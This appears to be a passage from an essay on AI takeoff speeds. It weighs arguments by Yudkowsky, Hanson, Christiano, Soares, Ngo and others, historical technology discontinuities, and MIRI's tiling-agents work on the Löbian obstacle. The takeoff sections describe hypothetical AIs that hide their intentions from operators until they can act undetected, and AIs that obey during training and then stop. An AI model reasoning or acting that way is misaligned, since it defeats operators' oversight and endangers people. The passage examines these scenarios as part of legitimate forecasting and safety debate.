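Yudkowsky had already argued, from the case of AlphaGo Zero, that AI could improve rapidly without redesigning itself. The AI company DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, in October 2017. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had learned from human experts' games and used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network and learned only by playing against itself. It reached a superhuman level in three days and became the strongest version so far.

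In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. Hanson had argued in 2008 that capability comes mostly from accumulated knowledge, and that a single project can't get far ahead because it depends on parts and methods from many others. AlphaGo Zero used none of the knowledge that Go players had accumulated over centuries, yet it played better than the versions that did. A single laboratory built it, with a simpler design than its predecessors'. Within two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any person.

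Yudkowsky admitted that most of his argument for a rapid takeoff had been about self-improvement, and that he would have lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's gains. He concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM". He acknowledged that Go is easier to learn than most things, because its rules are fixed and a program can play itself any number of times, but pointed out that people had needed centuries to learn the same game.

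Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple tool that outperforms people at a narrow task, like the many that computer science already had, such as methods for sorting lists and for fitting a line to data. He argued that most real problems still require complicated combinations of tools, and that managing the complexity is usually harder than finding the right tool. As in 2008, he accepted that an AI economy could grow faster than ours but doubted that one small system could outdo the rest of the world. He also repeated his estimate that, at past rates of progress, human-level AI might be centuries away. The language models of the following years have made that estimate very hard to defend.

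His narrower objection is better. AlphaGo Zero shows that human knowledge may matter little where a program can generate unlimited practice for itself and the result is always clear. It is much weaker evidence about how quickly an AI could learn to run a company or a laboratory, where practice is slow and results are ambiguous.

AlphaGo Zero also does not support the idea of a self-improving loop. Its play improved enormously, but the procedure that improved it did not change, because DeepMind's researchers had designed the network and the training method. In the terms Yudkowsky used in 2008, that procedure was the optimizer and the play was its product. If the case supports a sudden takeoff, it does so for reasons his main argument left out.

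### Up to human level, or beyond it

Yudkowsky also said that Ngo had misread the old argument. He said he had "always" presented self-improvement as a way for an already capable AI to go much further, never as the way AI would reach human-level generality. He said he had written so much about it because other people got stuck there. On this account, the success of deep learning doesn't bear on the old argument, which was about what happens after AI reaches that level. Yudkowsky still thought a sufficiently smart AI would improve explosively if people lost control of it.

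Soares had heard Ngo's criticism from several other people, and a year later he and Bensinger defended MIRI's arguments in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022). They wrote that critics were judging the arguments without knowing whom they were meant to answer. Around 2008, most people either ignored the subject or claimed that AI could not far exceed human ability or would barely change growth rates. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, for example, expected computing power to keep growing on its old trend even after AIs could contribute to the research.

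Soares argued that self-improvement was a conservative argument against such opponents. It showed one way a smart enough AI could far surpass people, and didn't require anyone to believe that AI would start out as a seed AI. DeepMind then extended AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and the Japanese game shogi with AlphaZero, which surpassed people at those games without redesigning itself. Soares concluded that events had gone further than the argument did, and so had vindicated it.

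This is half right. AlphaZero supports the claim that machines can go far beyond people, at least in board games, but it doesn't show that self-improvement would have produced the same result, or that MIRI's way of thinking about intelligence was a good guide to how AI would develop. Suppose I predict that a friend will arrive by noon because there is a morning train, and the friend arrives at ten by car. My prediction was right, and even cautious, but the friend's arrival isn't evidence about the train.

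Soares did accept some criticism. He wrote that MIRI's staff had been slow to see how far deep learning might go, and that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had made better predictions. At a conference in January 2015, Soares thought deep learning had roughly a 10 to 40 percent chance of reaching general AI. He thought seed AI had been Yudkowsky's best guess before deep learning succeeded, and a reasonable one in 2003, when no approach worked very well.

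A reader who reviewed the post objected that it left out the Singularity Institute's plan to build a seed AI. Around 2006 the institute's website asked for money to create "recursively self-improving AI that displays true general cognition". In a 2011 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky jokingly called the institute the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions". He then said its members tended to imagine a small team that has some deep new insights, works in a basement for a while, and creates an AI smart enough to reprogram itself, which sets off an intelligence explosion.

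Other documents support the reviewer. Some time after the institute's founding in July 2000, Yudkowsky added a note to *The Plan to Singularity* saying that much of the plan was obsolete. He wrote that the technological timeline had shrunk to "three stages of a seed AI", which a private research team would design. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Seed AI* lists the institute among the organizations trying to build one. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe the institute's main approach as promoting AI whose benevolent motives stay stable as it improves itself.

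Planning to build something is different from predicting that it will come first. Yudkowsky thought only an AI that could prove its own changes correct would reliably do what people want, so he had a reason to work on one even if he expected somebody else to succeed with a messier design. But the 2011 scenario was a prediction. In 2008, he had also considered it unlikely that programmers would smoothly bring an AI up to average human ability without much help from the AI, which is hard to reconcile with "always".

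At least one expert understood the institute's position in the way Yudkowsky later rejected. Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build general AI, complained that only people associated with the institute thought a "toddler-level" AI had a meaningful chance of modifying itself into a superintelligence. He thought such an AI would not be smart enough. Goertzel may have misunderstood them, but he knew the people and the field well.

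In the comments under the post by Soares and Bensinger, Christiano further objected that Hanson had also expected AIs to improve themselves very quickly, but only after other dramatic changes, beginning with software copies of human brains. Christiano therefore thought it was wrong to say that Hanson looked even more mistaken if dramatic things happened before self-improvement.

In reply, Soares guessed that he, Yudkowsky or both had once conflated the threshold at which an AI can usefully improve itself with other critical thresholds, and he apologized for the confusion. He thereby conceded part of Ngo's charge. If early MIRI researchers did not separate the different reasons for a jump, self-improvement could seem to explain all of them, and an argument about one stage of AI development could be mistaken for a forecast of the whole. Soares's history explains why they wrote so much about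 self-improvement, but the institute's own plans show that self-improvement was more than a way to win debates.

### Whether the same mistake carries over to consequentialism

Yudkowsky denied that an error about self-improvement would count against consequentialism. He thought consequentialism was a much simpler idea, and he saw almost no conceptual connection between the two beyond both belonging to his general view of how minds work. His reply has some merit, because self-improvement is an event that may come early, late or never, while consequentialism, as he uses the term, is part of what any mind does when it gets results across many kinds of problems. Self-improvement could therefore matter less than he thought without his being wrong about consequentialism.

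Yudkowsky's case for expected utility theory begins with inconsistent choices. Suppose somebody prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each trade they prefer. A trader can keep selling them the same three fruits until they run out of money. To avoid this kind of loss, Yudkowsky argued, a mind has to weigh possible outcomes by how much it wants them and how likely they are, which is what expected utility theory describes. He did not think the mind must do this consciously. Ngo pointed out that people often don't see instincts such as the one against killing as a means to any goal. Yudkowsky thought this showed only that people fail to notice how their own minds work.

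Ngo asked for evidence that the theory had made successful predictions. Yudkowsky offered the prediction that people want some things more than others, and that if a regulation stops someone from making money, they will look for a way around it. Ngo wanted more from a theory that was supposed to be deep, and pointed out that probability theory had led to surprising results such as the central limit theorem, which explains why sums of many random quantities tend to form a bell curve. Yudkowsky replied that we have only two major examples of general optimizers, natural selection and human beings, and have to reason from them even though we already know what they did. Ngo thought that having so few examples made the lack of new predictions more worrying.

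I think Ngo's demand was fair. Almost any theory of human behavior predicts that people pursue what they want, so observing that they do is little evidence for Yudkowsky's stronger claims about AI. He did make one testable prediction, which is that a large neural network trained until it solves many new kinds of problems will tend to weigh outcomes by value and probability and divide its resources among plans accordingly. But that prediction doesn't address whether such an AI will develop suddenly.

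Yudkowsky's argument for a sudden change depended on a claim he made in passing. Ngo had said that human minds evolved for a different environment, and that people still pursue goals effectively today only because they can reflect on their own thinking, or because the modern environment is similar enough. Yudkowsky disagreed. He wrote, "The human brain is large but the coherence in it is simple", and said that a simple pattern can carry over to situations that are only weakly similar. His favorite illustration was that natural selection shaped people to run around the savanna, yet they also went to the moon.

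### The sharp left turn

In June 2022, Soares turned that idea into a forecast in *A central AI alignment problem*. He expected that at some point a team would train an AI whose abilities suddenly began to carry over far beyond its training. The AI would master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world more or less by itself, probably without explicit training for its most impressive feats. He called this a "sharp left turn".

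Once a child learns to carry digits, they can add numbers of any length, not just the sums they have memorized. Soares believes something similar is true of thinking in general. In his view, many different tasks teach an AI the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and those lessons have a "simple logical structure" behind them, as the laws of arithmetic lie behind many facts about bags of apples. He compares good thinking to a well that a system slides into if you push it far enough.

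Soares thinks an AI's goals have no such well. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, and gave them hunger and sexual desire as rough means to that end. When people became able to reason about evolution, they invented condoms rather than trying to have as many descendants as possible. Similarly, an AI might learn to obey its operators during training and then stop when its abilities take off. Soares complained in a follow-up post that researchers were neglecting this problem.

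The sharp left turn does not require the AI to rewrite itself. Soares says that self-improvement is one way it might happen, but notes that people far surpass other animals without understanding or controlling their own minds well enough to improve them recursively. He is therefore mainly arguing for sudden emergence, which Garfinkel had complained that the classic writings mostly assumed. Good and Yudkowsky had argued at greatest length for explosive feedback.

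The idea that good thinking has a simple logical structure is also a second way that theorizing about idealized agents could lead someone to expect a sudden jump in capability. That structure is very close to the ideal that agent foundations researchers were trying to describe. If real systems tend toward that ideal as they become more capable, its simplicity might explain how one system could become good at everything at once.

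But a simple ideal does not by itself make progress toward it sudden. A program might learn to carry digits correctly in three-digit sums, make mistakes in longer ones, and improve over several years until it can add numbers of any length, even though the rule it is learning is simple. Soares himself says that people surpass chimpanzees at an enormous variety of skills without being very close to the ideal. To predict a sharp turn, he needs to show that a system will make most of the useful progress quickly, and we can't work out from the laws of good reasoning how quickly a particular machine will learn to follow them.

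His main evidence is again human evolution, since our species sharply changed the trends for how fast and how high an animal can travel and how much it can carry. He mentions three common replies: that natural selection was not optimizing intelligently, that humans may not have been so far above the earlier trend, and that the decisive change was culture, which AI developers already have. He chose not to argue against these further in the post, so readers unconvinced by the comparison in 2013 have little new reason to accept it.

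A defender of his view in the comments on the self-improvement post offered a better reason to expect a threshold. People use the same mental equipment for astrophysics, biotechnology and economics, rather than a separately evolved part of the brain for each, and these sciences appeared within a few decades or centuries of one another. An AI able to do one science might therefore be able to do the rest. This argument is good support for generality but weaker support for suddenness, because people had modern brains for tens of thousands of years before they had modern science. Something slower also had to happen.

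Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), reviewed both Soares's case and the opposite case, that an AI's good behavior will generalize further than its abilities. He argued that the usual comparison with evolution is poor and proposed a replacement, which gave him reasons for both reassurance and concern. He traced part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much an AI learns on its own and how much under human supervision. That balance depends on how developers choose to train their systems, and it can't be determined from the theory of ideal reasoning.

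Soares wrote that he might change his mind if AI passed certain levels of ability without a sharp turn, but he could not say in advance which levels. He also conceded that people who doubt him now will probably go on doubting until it is too late, because he expects little new evidence before the turn, and he called this an inconvenient property of his view. The view is also hard to test because years of steady progress would count against it only once AI had reached a level he had not named.

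## The case for continuous progress

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano argued that AI will transform the world economy before any system becomes powerful enough to take over the world, and that the change will be visible in growth figures years in advance. Anyone can test this forecast against economic statistics. Soares later could not name a level of AI ability that would count against his own forecast.

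Christiano thought an intelligence explosion was very likely, but he disagreed that the world would look much as usual until it began. In Garfinkel's terms, he accepted explosive feedback but rejected sudden emergence. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Yudkowsky replied to the essay passage by passage in a September 2021 chat, and he and Christiano then argued for about two hours (transcript in Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

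### Worse versions come first

Christiano's argument has two premises. The first is that a somewhat worse version of a thing is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so people build it earlier. The second is that a somewhat worse version of an extremely powerful AI would affect economic growth and military strength almost as much. If both are true, the world will already be changing very fast when the extremely powerful AI arrives.

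Christiano also argued that investors would have a reason to build the worse version first. He reasoned that if a company can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth spending half as much on an AI that could only transform the world, because the owner would collect six months of enormous profits.

Christiano's argument doesn't depend on how an AI thinks. He could have made the same argument about engines or medicines, and it is just as good an objection to anyone who expects a sudden takeoff, whatever their reason.

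Yudkowsky granted that precursors always exist but denied that they need to have much effect. By his account, AlphaGo added only a little to earlier AI, yet it broke the trend in Go. A year before Bitcoin, nobody had launched a cryptocurrency with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The first nuclear reactor did have a predecessor that could almost sustain a chain reaction, but that predecessor was the same pile of material an hour earlier.

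He gave another example in which an AI tries to deceive people. If it can hide only 95 percent of the meaning of its actions, it expects its operators to catch it and does nothing, but if it can hide all of the meaning, it acts. The second AI might be only slightly more capable than the first and arrive two hours later, but the operators would see a harmless system turn into a catastrophic one.

This example does rely on something like an idealized agent. The AI has to choose its actions by their expected outcomes, and do it well enough to wait for the right moment. A clumsier system would try too early and get caught, giving people the kind of warning that gradualists expect. The example is also about behavior. Even if an AI hides its intentions until the last moment, its other abilities may have been earning its owners a great deal of money for years.

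### The four-year test

By Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if a four-year doubling of world output comes before the first one-year doubling. He expected a similar pattern earlier on, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. These are the average growth rates that the doublings require:

| World output doubles in | Average growth per year |
|---|---|
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
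| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

When Christiano and Yudkowsky talked, the world economy was growing by 3 or 4 percent a year. Suppose growth instead rose to 10 percent, then 15, 22 and 30 percent in successive years. Output would double in those four years. If it then grew by 50 percent and 100 percent over the next two years, the world would have had a slow takeoff, and its economy would be six times its original size. At 3 percent a year, it would have grown by about a fifth over the same six years.

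Christiano described the opposing view as one in which growth goes from 3 percent to 3,000 percent a year without stopping at 30. Yudkowsky said this was not his view. He expected growth to stay at about 5 percent until an AI killed everyone within seconds, so the takeoff would never appear in growth statistics.

Yudkowsky thought world output tends to stay on its trend because laws and bureaucracies limit it more than a lack of cleverness does. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the remaining time went into getting permission to sell it. Many places forbid people to build houses, and he expected them to forbid AIs to build houses too. On this view, AI could improve enormously without much effect on growth until it was capable enough to ignore governments. Christiano answered that there was plenty of room for growth in factories, solar panels, robots, computer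 chips and mining equipment, and that the world's countries probably wouldn't all refuse to build them.

Yudkowsky's expectation of ordinary growth therefore came from his opinion of governments, and he could have held it without any theory of ideal optimizers. He needed other premises, about what a sufficiently capable AI would do, to conclude that this growth would end suddenly.

Another weakness of the test is that AI can develop smoothly and still fail it. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. Suppose the AI part starts at 1 percent of world output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows by 3 percent. If total output starts at 100, it reaches about 112 after one year, 205 after two and 1,108 after three. The first one-year doubling begins about thirteen months in, when output is about a quarter larger than it was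 four years earlier. This takeoff would count as fast under Christiano's test, although the AI part grew at the same percentage rate throughout. If the AI part tripled each year instead, the takeoff would count as slow.

So the test measures when AI affects the economy, which is only indirectly related to whether its abilities jump. The test is still useful to people who want to know how much warning they will get.

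Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for an earlier sign that could settle their disagreement. Christiano thought the world would very likely see a year of 10 percent economic growth before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed that such growth, if AI had clearly caused it, would look like the start of Christiano's forecast coming true, though he did not think his own view ruled it out. He had more trouble naming an observation that would favor his side before the end of the world, and suggested that he might get credit about six months beforehand.

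Christiano said he could accept that their views predicted the same things until the end, but that Yudkowsky then shouldn't claim that events such as AlphaGo had proved him right. This was a fair complaint. Yudkowsky said he would not be very surprised if Codex, OpenAI's new programming assistant, stagnated for five years or improved massively in two. Christiano expected its value to start small and grow steadily, perhaps doubling every year. His forecast was narrower, so he would deserve more credit if it came true.

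### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano regarded the difference between humans and chimpanzees as the best argument for a jump. He answered that evolution selected chimps for surviving and reproducing as chimps, which has little to do with the abilities that make humans powerful, such as designing technology, doing science and passing on knowledge. Small changes might therefore have made chimps much better at these things long before those changes evolved.

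Christiano expects AI to improve in relatively small steps because developers select for usefulness all along. Similarly, a racing stable that breeds for speed in every generation improves its records gradually, while a farmer who breeds horses for their looks may one day get an extraordinarily fast one by accident. If he is right, an AI at the "chimp" stage would be far more useful than a chimp, which evolution did not select for usefulness.

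This answer addresses evidence from biology, so it would matter just as much to someone who had never read any decision theory but was impressed by how far humans surpass apes.

Yudkowsky called Christiano's reasoning an argument from ignorance. He said Christiano had given a reason why AI might develop differently from human intelligence, and then gone back to assuming that AI would develop smoothly. Yudkowsky argued that natural selection can add only a few genes at a time, so a fairly small change to an ape's brain must be able to open up many fields at once. People evolved to chip stone axes and outwit each other, and the same brains later built nuclear power plants. In his view, brain designs with such broad abilities exist whatever evolution was selecting for, and AI researchers may come across one.

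He granted that current AI might take a smoother path. Its training method stores vast numbers of shallow patterns, so a system can cover many subjects before it understands any of them deeply. His reply shows that a jump is possible, but not whether researchers will find such a design before shallower systems have transformed the economy, which is what he and Christiano disagreed about.

Ngo examined Christiano's answer in more detail in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He divided it into two claims and gave each a rough probability:

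- Simple changes would make chimps or other animals much better at accumulating culture (50 percent).
- AI developers will continually pursue every simple change that would make their systems much more powerful (30 percent).

Christiano's answer is right only if both claims are true. If they are independent, Ngo's numbers imply about a 15 percent chance of that, though he warned that it was very hard to state either claim precisely.

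To assess the first claim, Ngo asked why no other animal has anything like human culture. He gave a 45 percent probability to the explanation that best fits Christiano's view, that evolution did not directly select for culture. For example, language is useless without both a speaker and a listener, so an animal gains little by being the first to talk. But he gave 40 percent to the, possibility that culture isn't very useful until an animal has other skills. If each animal copies a technique correctly 90 percent of the time, the technique lasts for about ten copies before an error. At 95 percent, it lasts for about twenty. A small improvement in memory or attention could therefore double how long discoveries survive, and steady progress in AI might have similarly abrupt effects. Ngo gave the remaining 15 percent to the possibility that culture was too complex for other animals to acquire.

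His doubts about the second claim are more damaging, because they don't depend on what happened to apes. AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in the book *Perceptrons*. Today's developers choose a training procedure rather than designing a neural network's details, and the procedure adjusts the network in ways they don't fully understand. They may train it on whatever they can measure easily and hope that broader abilities follow, as happened with the language model GPT-3. A developer who does this is in much the same position as evolution, and may be surprised by the result.

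Ngo concluded that Christiano's argument was plausible but far from fully convincing, and moved only slightly toward expecting a very fast takeoff. He also said that both men expected something much faster than any mainstream view, so researchers might learn more by comparing the two with everybody else.

Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, later offered a different reason to discount the human case. Evolution changes the genes that set up a brain. Each brain then learns from scratch, taking billions of small steps in the time evolution takes one, and almost everything it learned is lost when it dies. Once people could pass on what they knew, each generation could build on the last, and progress suddenly became much faster. Pope argues that any process with this structure must produce a sharp turn once learning can be passed on, and that developers do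 not train AI this way.

Developers do train each new model from scratch. Under the heading *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope replies that every leading model uses several times the computing power of the one before, so reusing the earlier work would save relatively little. Human culture made available about a billion times more learning than evolution had been able to use, and he sees no comparable reserve in AI research. If he is right, the human jump was real but had a cause that does not apply to AI. This rules out only one kind of hidden reserve, however, and does not affect Ngo's point about overlooked ideas.

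### Before AI is good at improving itself

Christiano answered the argument from recursive self-improvement by saying that AI will be mediocre at self-improvement before it is excellent at it. He expected that AI would at some point make the whole research field twice as productive, and that the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three months. He expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, so its abilities might take around a year to double at that point. He saw no reason for AI to be behind people one day and doubling its abilities every ten seconds the next.

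Here the gradualist objection comes closest to being about idealized agents. Christiano considered factors that Yudkowsky's 2008 picture of a self-improving AI leaves out, such as human colleagues, tasks that AI can only partly do, and delays that slow the whole field. His objection resembles Ngo's argument that the abstraction had hidden a long middle period.

Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops do not behave so smoothly, and returned to his comparison with a nuclear pile. If each neutron produces an average of 0.999 new neutrons, the reaction dies out, but a small increase to 1.001 makes it grow without limit.

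He was right about the threshold, but growth above it can still be slow. If each generation has 1.001 times as many neutrons as the last, the number of neutrons takes about 693 generations to double. That is very little time if a generation lasts a fraction of a second, but about 58 years if each generation is a month-long research project. The comparison therefore supports a sudden takeoff only with further assumptions about how long each round of improvement takes and how much it gains.

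Yudkowsky did offer a timescale. People took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to barely being able to build AI, which is very fast by evolutionary standards. He thought the equivalent for AI was perhaps a month, or possibly an hour. Christiano based his timescale on the current pace of AI research, which people can observe, though it could become a poor guide once AI does most of the work.

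### Thresholds and missing insights

Some people expect a jump when AI becomes general enough to learn anything if given enough time. Christiano thought that if generality is so valuable, developers will accept slower or more expensive systems to get it early. The first general systems would then be weak and improve for years before they transformed anything.

Yudkowsky found it very plausible that the first general AI would be weaker than a human. But he pointed out that its developers might respond to this exciting result by giving the AI a hundred times more computing power. Christiano had argued that generality would come early, but he still needed to show that several years would pass between an AI that could double the economy and one that could end the world.

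A single missing insight could also cause a jump. Christiano thought such insights were historically rare, especially in fields where many people compete for large rewards. He did not count AlphaGo as a counterexample because, as he said in a follow-up conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, people had invested extremely little in Go programs before DeepMind took an interest. Rapid progress is unsurprising when a large laboratory takes over from individual programmers. He expected powerful AI to emerge from an industry that was investing trillions of dollars, where nobody could get so far ahead so cheaply.

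Yudkowsky answered that inventors often succeed away from where most of the money goes. The Wright brothers received almost none of what the world was spending on transport. A small team might similarly build the decisive AI system "off to one side" of a trillion-dollar industry. He said Christiano had assumed that AI would have no secrets left, using the investor Peter Thiel's term for important truths that people could discover but few know. In a world without secrets, he argued, factories for the newest kind of vaccine would already have existed when Covid-19 appeared, because investors would have foreseen the demand.

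He was accusing the gradualists of relying on their own idealization, a market that overlooks nothing. The accusation has some force, but Christiano's argument doesn't need a perfect market, only enough well-funded competitors to find most of the large, cheap improvements before one of them becomes decisive. Ngo noticed, however, that if a good idea is worth more when computing power is plentiful, an idea that everyone overlooks for ten years may cause a much larger jump than it would have at the start.

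This disagreement could be tested before a takeoff. Christiano estimated that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and development in 2021, and he expected investment, and probably revenue, to reach trillions of dollars. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model.

### How often technology jumps

Christiano's claim that most technologies improve gradually needs evidence from history. AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridge spans, the price of books and the strength of explosives. The researchers counted the discontinuities that were both large (equal to at least a century of progress) and robust (the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out).

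Ten events passed both tests:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable
- the second transatlantic telegraph cable
- the first nonstop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the Paris Gun, a German cannon of the First World War
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile
- a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures

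Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large and robust discontinuity. The researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treated this figure as a rough upper limit. The average trend had about one such jump per thousand years, but these jumps accounted for an average of 14 percent of a trend's total progress. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, wrote that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

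Some of her findings support Christiano. Jumps were more common in particular features of a product, such as a ship's size, than in measures of how well it did its main job. We would expect this if people make steadier progress on the things they care about most, although Grace left that question open. Image recognition, the only AI trend in the study besides chess, also had no discontinuity of more than ten years.

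Other cases show how gradual improvements can produce the kind of jump Yudkowsky described. Early airplanes got a little faster and flew a little farther each year, but this did not speed up travel between Europe and America until a plane could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The first to do so, in 1919, crossed the ocean at about four times the speed of the fastest passenger liners. Ballistic missiles are an even clearer case. A missile has no power for most of its flight, so it cannot cross the Atlantic unless it is already traveling at thousands of miles an hour. Grace thought that people watching the progress of rockets could have predicted the jump. It would have come without warning to anyone who tracked only the speed of transatlantic crossings.

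The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the bias in AI Impacts' choice of cases. For *a prior for technological discontinuities*, he took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, read about each one and judged whether its progress had ever jumped. He thought 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He classed 12 of the jumps as big, which gives a rate of 24 percent across the sample. This is much higher than the base rate suggested in AI Impacts' review of arguments about AGI, which described the rate for technologies in general as "extremely low".

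The two counts measure slightly different things. Sempere used his own judgment and included technologies without good numerical records, such as printing. He guessed that about a third of his big jumps would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would leave 4 in 50. For AI, he raised his estimate to about 30 percent, partly because he thought GPT-3 might have been a jump. He admitted that he had no principled method for making this adjustment.

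A reply from AI Impacts' side pointed out that many of Sempere's categories were very broad. "Aviation" includes speed, range, altitude, cost and much else, and even if jumps are rare, a category with so many trends will probably contain one. A jump at some point in a technology's history is also much more likely than a jump at the particular moment when it becomes dangerous. Therefore, neither Sempere's 24 percent nor AI Impacts' one jump per thousand years is the probability of a sudden takeoff.

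These counts are relevant to any prediction of a sudden takeoff, whether the idea came from ideal optimizers, apes or the atomic bomb. Someone who predicts one can reply that AI is unlike other technologies, but then has to explain which difference makes a jump more likely.

One reader of Sempere's post doubted that such counts were useful, because a trend can look smooth to a specialist and still surprise everyone else. Europeans improved their large ships over centuries, but the reader asked whether that progress would have seemed continuous to the Aztecs.

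## What the theory of self-modifying agents implies about speed

MIRI's mathematical theory of self-modifying agents does not imply a sudden takeoff. Its theorems are about whether an agent can trust its successor, and the claims about speed come from separate and much simpler models of growth. This matters because anyone who expects AI to depart from the usual pattern of gradual progress needs a reason to treat it as an exception. Self-modification is the obvious candidate, since earlier technologies such as bridges and steamships never redesigned themselves. If theorizing about idealized agents implied a sudden takeoff, the implication should therefore appear in the theory of self-modification.

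### Trusting a successor

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff posed the tiling-agents problem in 2013. An agent that can rewrite its own code or build a replacement will do so only if it can establish that the new agent will pursue the same goals. The new agent will later face the same decision about its own successor. The abstract of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* describes agents that approve "the construction of highly similar agents, creating a repeating pattern", like tiles on a floor.

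The agent can't settle the question by predicting everything its successor will do, because it would then already be as smart as the successor. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* illustrates this with Deep Blue. Its programmers didn't know what moves it would make against Garry Kasparov, but they knew how it searched through possible games, which gave them good reason to believe it would try to win and reason effectively. Vingean reflection, named after Vernor Vinge, is this kind of abstract reasoning about a mind whose exact choices one can't predict.

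AIXI is little help in understanding self-improvement. It is defined as separate from its environment, so nothing it does can change its own code. It also already makes the best choices its definition allows, so a theory of self-improvement has to start from an agent that can still improve.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) uses a framework in which the agent is part of its environment. The agent's future versions are part of that environment too, and it has to convince itself that they will behave well. Fallenstein and Soares expected a self-improving AI to modify itself regularly but usually leave most of its design intact.

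### How Löb's theorem blocks the obvious proof

Their agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing. A clever but untrusted program, the suggester, proposes another action and supplies a formal proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it takes the default.

This agent should never do worse than its default, because it takes an alternative only when it has a proof that the alternative is at least as good. We believe that whatever it can prove is true.

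Now suppose the agent is considering a rewrite that would keep this design but improve the suggester. To approve the rewrite by the same argument, the agent must prove within its own formal system that whatever its successor proves is true. If the successor uses the same system, the agent has to prove that its own system is trustworthy.

In 1955, Martin Löb published the theorem that prevents this. Here □P means "the system can prove P". A system that trusted itself completely would prove □P → P ("if P is provable, then P is true") for every sentence P. By Löb's theorem, any system capable of ordinary arithmetic that proves □P → P also proves P.

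*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) identifies three conditions behind the theorem:

- If the system proves X, it also proves □X.
- The system proves □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y), so it can reason about combining its own proofs.
- The system proves □X → □□X, so whenever X is provable, it is also provable that X is provable.

The proof also needs a sentence that refers to itself. Logicians can construct a sentence L that is equivalent to □L → P, or "if this sentence is provable, then P". Suppose the system proves □P → P. Then:

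1. L implies □L → P, so the first two conditions give □L → (□□L → □P).
2. The third condition gives □L → □□L, and therefore □L → □P.
3. Since the system proves □P → P, it also proves □L → P.
4. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so the system has proved L.
5. By the first condition, it also proves □L.
6. Steps 3 and 5 together give P.

The argument also works when P is false. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where P is "0 = 1". In that case, □P → P is equivalent to the claim that the system is consistent, so a system that proves its own consistency also proves that 0 = 1.

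For the agent, P is the claim that every available action is at least as good as the successor's default. If the agent could prove that its own proofs are always right, it would also prove that the successor's default is the worst possible policy, whatever that default is. An agent that uses a standard, consistent system avoids this absurdity, but it can't approve even an obviously safe rewrite in this way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

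Telling the agent to trust its successors doesn't work either. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent that wants somebody to press a button and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will still get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so it waits. The next version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

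Researchers have found several partial ways around the obstacle. An agent can start with a stronger formal system and hand its successor a slightly weaker one, which the stronger system can prove sound. In Fallenstein and Soares's example, the agent starts seven levels up and can justify only seven rewrites. They also describe an endless sequence of systems that lets an agent keep approving rewrites, as long as it needs to trust its successors only about a limited kind of claim, such as "up to time *t*, the AI does not destroy the world".

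*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. The two logics in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* avoid the obstacle for agents that reason about knowledge and belief. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They also sketch conditions under which agents that maximize expected utility keep their properties over time. But one earlier probabilistic system still procrastinated like the agent with the button.

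### What the theorems leave out

None of these results contains a rate of improvement. Time appears only as a sequence of steps of unspecified length, so the theorem about the agent that can justify seven rewrites holds whether the agent makes them in an afternoon or over seventy years.

The results also don't require the successors to get better at anything. An agent that kept replacing itself with an exact copy forever would tile without becoming any smarter. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats building a more intelligent successor as a harder version of the problem. It adds that a good theory should also cover an agent that "just continues learning and growing for so many years" that it far surpasses its past self. So the same problem of trust arises even in a very slow takeoff.

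The obstacle suggests a slow takeoff only for agents that won't rewrite themselves without proof that the rewrite is safe. According to the abstract of "Vingean Reflection" in MIRI's *New report* (2015), real agents are unlikely to base their behavior entirely on formal proofs. A less careful program could rewrite itself repeatedly without such proof.

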